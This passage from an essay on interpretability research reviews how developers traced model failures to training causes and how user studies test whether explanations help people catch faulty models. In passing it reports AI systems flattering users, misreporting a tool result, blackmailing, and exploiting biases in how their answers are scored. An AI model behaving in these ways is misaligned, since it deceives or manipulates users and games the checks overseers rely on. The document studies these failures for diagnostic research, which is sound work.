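The main cases differ in the evidence that pointed to a cause and in the experiment that would confirm it.

| Failure | Decisive evidence | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Knowledge of what the update had changed | Retrain with each combination of changes |
| Goblins | Counts by personality and a comparison of rewards | Retrain without the reward and affected data |
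| Misreported tool result | An attribution graph | Suppress the earlier answer |
| Wrong language | Descriptions of activations, then a data search | Retrain without the malformed pairs |
| Blackmail | Training with different data | Train on other skills alone |

Reading activations was most useful when the puzzling behavior appeared within a single conversation. It would have been a poor way to find the goblins, because one mention of a goblin is harmless and the pattern appeared only over a great many answers. Counting a word takes almost no compute, whereas a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens this way.

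Even in the language case, a simpler method might have worked. The activations gave the researchers a reason to look for translated prompts, but they already knew the model was replying to English prompts in a foreign language. A program could have searched the fine-tuning data for English prompts paired with foreign-language replies.

A test with a planted fault supports this combination of internal clues and data search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI investigators a model that had learned, from invented documents, to exploit known biases in how its answers were scored. Investigators with a natural language autoencoder could identify this cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When investigators could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, they often found them almost at once. They did worse when they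 could also search the data from later training, because they assumed the fault had started there and spent most of their searches on that data.

None of the developers credits influence functions with finding a cause, although four of the five investigations led to training data or rewards. Searching for a word or a type of example was enough to trace the goblins and the malformed pairs. For GPT-4o, the suspected cause was a reward, so influence functions, which score training documents, could not have identified it.

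### What outsiders can check

The companies chose which failures to describe, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's tools usually lead to a training cause or whether the language case was a rare success. Outsiders also can't repeat most of the work without OpenAI's reward signals or the early version of Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but usually gave an even one if its system prompt rewarded even numbers. The result appeared not to replicate on the public version, which the researchers attribute to sensitivity to technical settings.

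Public databases of AI incidents give little help in tracing failures to a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies contribute to these databases voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive information such as an agent's chain of thought. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to use.

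METR's visit to OpenAI suggests that outsiders can examine a failure without the company publishing its data. OpenAI could still redact the report, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Companies could also make their own reports easier to assess with little risk to their secrets. For example, OpenAI could say how many datasets it audited for goblins, and Anthropic could say how many malformed pairs it found and whether it has trained a model without them.

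## Studies of people using explanations

The engineers who traced the goblins and the badly translated prompts knew how to question the output of their tools. Many people who read explanations have less time or training, and a correct explanation doesn't help them if they miss the fault it reveals. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving people a faulty model and an explanation, then recording what they notice and decide.

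### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known study of this kind, from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. They chose 20 training images so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other images, the classifier labeled an image "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

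Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course looked at ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten images with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

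Nearly half the students had thought of the snow without an explanation, so the two errors were already a strong clue. No control group looked at the images twice without explanations, so part of the increase may have come from students thinking harder when they answered the same questions again, though that seems unlikely to account for all of it. The study also didn't test a sound classifier, so part of the fall in trust could have been general suspicion. In one of Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, some explanations lowered people's ratings of sound and faulty models alike.

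A later experiment with images of wolves and huskies included a better control. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), one group saw a map of the image unrelated to the classifier, to account for the possibility that people try harder when shown anything that looks like an explanation. Every attribution method tested helped people more than this map did, which suggests that the content of the explanations mattered.

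Ribeiro and colleagues also used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism to test a more practical decision, which of two classifiers to choose. One had learned from the original posts, and the other from posts with many misleading words removed, such as those in message headers. The first got 94.0% of held-out posts right and the second 88.6%, but on websites about the same subjects the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Someone who looked only at the held-out posts would have chosen the worse classifier. Workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk who saw explanations were good at picking the better one, even when the explanations came from a simpler method than LIME.

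Other workers, who were not machine-learning experts, read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words to remove. After three rounds of marking and retraining, which took under 11 minutes of a worker's time in total, the classifiers did much better on the websites. This is stronger evidence than the husky study because people's judgements led to a repair that worked on new data. But no group marked words without seeing explanations, so a plain list of common words might have worked too.

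### Readable models and apartment prices

A model that people can read might be expected to make its mistakes easier to catch. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The simplest version of the model was

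price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × area in square feet

Some people saw the formula and others saw only its prediction. Some used this version and others used one with eight inputs. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

The important test was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which makes the prediction much too high. The formula showed the cause of this error, but in three of the four experiments, people who saw the formula corrected the error less than people who saw only the prediction.

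| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of showing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Actual New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller corrections without the warning, no clear difference with it |

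Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload kept people who were busy with the formula from noticing the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because a warning about the rooms removed the disadvantage. The third experiment is also consistent with this, since people had already thought about each apartment for themselves, but its design differed from the others in several ways.

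Seeing the short formula helped people predict the model's output, but it did not make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people with a model estimated the prices of these apartments better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the prediction, then

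weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and revises the estimate to $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-input formula and people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions. It also did not differ significantly between people told that the predictions came from a model and people told that they came from a human expert.

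These results come from members of the public doing a single prediction task with very simple models. The researchers found the formula useful for debugging. When they looked for faults, they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. The same formula distracted participants who were trying to price an apartment.

### Data scientists and faulty data

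Professionals examining a model also missed faults. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a model that used 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six worked with a model made of readable curves, from the same family as the pneumonia model. The other five used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees.

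The researchers asked questions meant to bring out six problems, four of which they had planted in the data.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The same employer type recorded under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not describe people today | 10 of 11 |
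| Explanations of 20 errors are too few to suggest how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

The group had 44 chances to find one of the four planted faults and did so 11 times. The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. They did much better at noticing the age of the data, but the researchers had asked them directly whether the model would still work.

Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One noticed the spike at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Trained people can therefore see direct evidence of a fault and mistake it for a real pattern. Every participant used a tool, so the results don't show whether the tools made people worse at finding faults.

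Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident in the model than the other participants, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or to rate it as unready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. The ratings had no consequences for the participants, so they may have taken less care than they would in a real decision.

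The charts were hard to read. For each of the three kinds of chart, at most 5.6% of people could accurately describe what the score represented. People who saw the readable curves answered factual questions about their charts more accurately than people who saw SHAP charts. More experienced people read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. These findings suggest that design and training can help, though experienced people may just be more cautious in general.

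### Finding a telling case and recognising it

In the husky study, the researchers had already found a revealing example, in which the explanation highlighted snow, and they asked the students how the classifier told the animals apart. In the apartment experiments, participants had to notice an unusual apartment while estimating its price and then connect it to a number in the formula, without being asked to look for a fault in the model.

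The researchers in Kaur's study helped the data scientists by asking about the relevant inputs, such as the relationship between age and income, but many still failed to recognise the problem. It was harder to notice than a model's use of snow to identify wolves, because a spike at age 38 looks suspicious only to someone who considers how the missing ages were filled in.

Software can help people find revealing cases. Ribeiro and colleagues had a program choose posts whose explanations together covered many of the important words, and workers who saw these posts picked the better classifier much more often than workers who saw random ones. The apartment warning served a similar purpose. But to recognise a fault, people need to know the subject or how the data was collected, which they can't learn from a clearer chart.

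### People judging language models

None of these experiments involved a language model, so they don't show whether highlighted words, traced sources, feature descriptions or reasoning text help people judge a chatbot's answers. A chatbot's reader may have to check a long answer on an unfamiliar subject instead of one label or price.

User studies of explanations are uncommon in the main machine-learning literature. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that only 11% included one, though their sample leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where such studies are more common. About 26% of the papers demonstrated applications to language. If these included user studies at the same rate, about 18 papers would have both, and not all of them would concern large language models.

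In newer work, Kim and colleagues had three experts use their software to check the labels of 16,384 sparse autoencoder features. The study tests whether specialists can organise a large checking task, but three people are too few to measure how much the software improves their judgement. Human teams also took part in the 2025 auditing game, but the larger benchmark that followed used a language model as the investigator, so its results may not hold for people, who might find different evidence persuasive.

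An experiment with people would need to measure more than overall accuracy. Suppose reviewers check 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| Answer with highlights | 78 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 82 |

In this invented example, highlights improve overall accuracy by two points, but reviewers accept 16 wrong answers instead of 10. The highlights made reviewers more trusting, which is useful only if right answers are common and mistakes do little harm. A third group with random highlights would show whether reviewers were responding to the explanation's content, as the unrelated map did for wolves and huskies.

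### Whether researchers and developers use the results

People who use explanation methods often believe the methods help. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 26 said that explanations had been moderately or significantly beneficial. But 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Respondents were also more likely to choose a method because it was easy to use than because rigorous research supported it. Kaur's participants were confident in charts they misunderstood, so reports of benefit are weak evidence without a measured outcome.

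In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation network of 185,384 papers around two leading language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP. They defined interpretability and analysis research broadly, including studies of models' behavior as well as their inner workings. Most citations to this research came from outside the field. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from that year.

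The researchers also read several hundred papers to see how they used interpretability findings. Many new methods drew heavily on interpretability research, but the most influential work outside the field cited it without depending on it. Similarly, in a survey of 138 people in language processing, most thought that progress would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Of five areas, respondents considered it least important for engineering large language models, where 31% said it was not important. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did.

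Mosbach and colleagues collected these responses in early 2024, before most of the developers' investigations of flattery, goblins and blackmail. Citation counts would also not include companies that used a method without publishing. The study is therefore better evidence about research than about how engineers repair commercial models.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they enable

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it enables outside the field. It counts an action only if people would not have taken it without the insight. Even the discovery of the malformed translation pairs might not pass this demanding test.

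Orgad and colleagues rate work by how precisely it specifies an action, from a vague remark that the results could help safety to exact instructions. They also rate how well anyone has tested the action. They want researchers to compare the action with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and to check that it doesn't damage other abilities. As an example of useful work, they cite Agia and colleagues, who used influence functions to identify harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data. The robot then achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

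They blame the shortage of such results partly on incentives, since journals and conferences accept new methods without a demonstrated use and may dismiss practical work as mere engineering. They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. That share is high for a workshop on the subject, but it depends on how many reviewers read each paper. Three independent reviewers would produce it if each flagged about 8% of papers. The 21.8% figure also measures only reviewers' opinions, so the papers that weren't flagged may not have led to any action either.

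The main objection is that useful discoveries often begin without a use in mind. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responds to Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme by comparing the field to seventeenth-century Venetian glassmaking, which was also going through a transformation. As Orgad and colleagues summarise his argument, researchers don't yet know which techniques will lead to practical insights, so they should keep following their curiosity.

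Orgad and colleagues accept this and give an example. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that some layers of a language model work like a memory that matches patterns and retrieves associated information. They suggested no specific action, but other researchers later built on the proposal to edit facts stored in models. A strict demand for immediate use might have discouraged the original work.

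One success doesn't show how often exploratory research produces useful results, because unsuccessful projects are easier to forget. A fairer test would be to choose a group of exploratory papers when they are published, then check several years later whether any had changed how people train, repair or use models. Funders could do this without asking researchers to predict applications.
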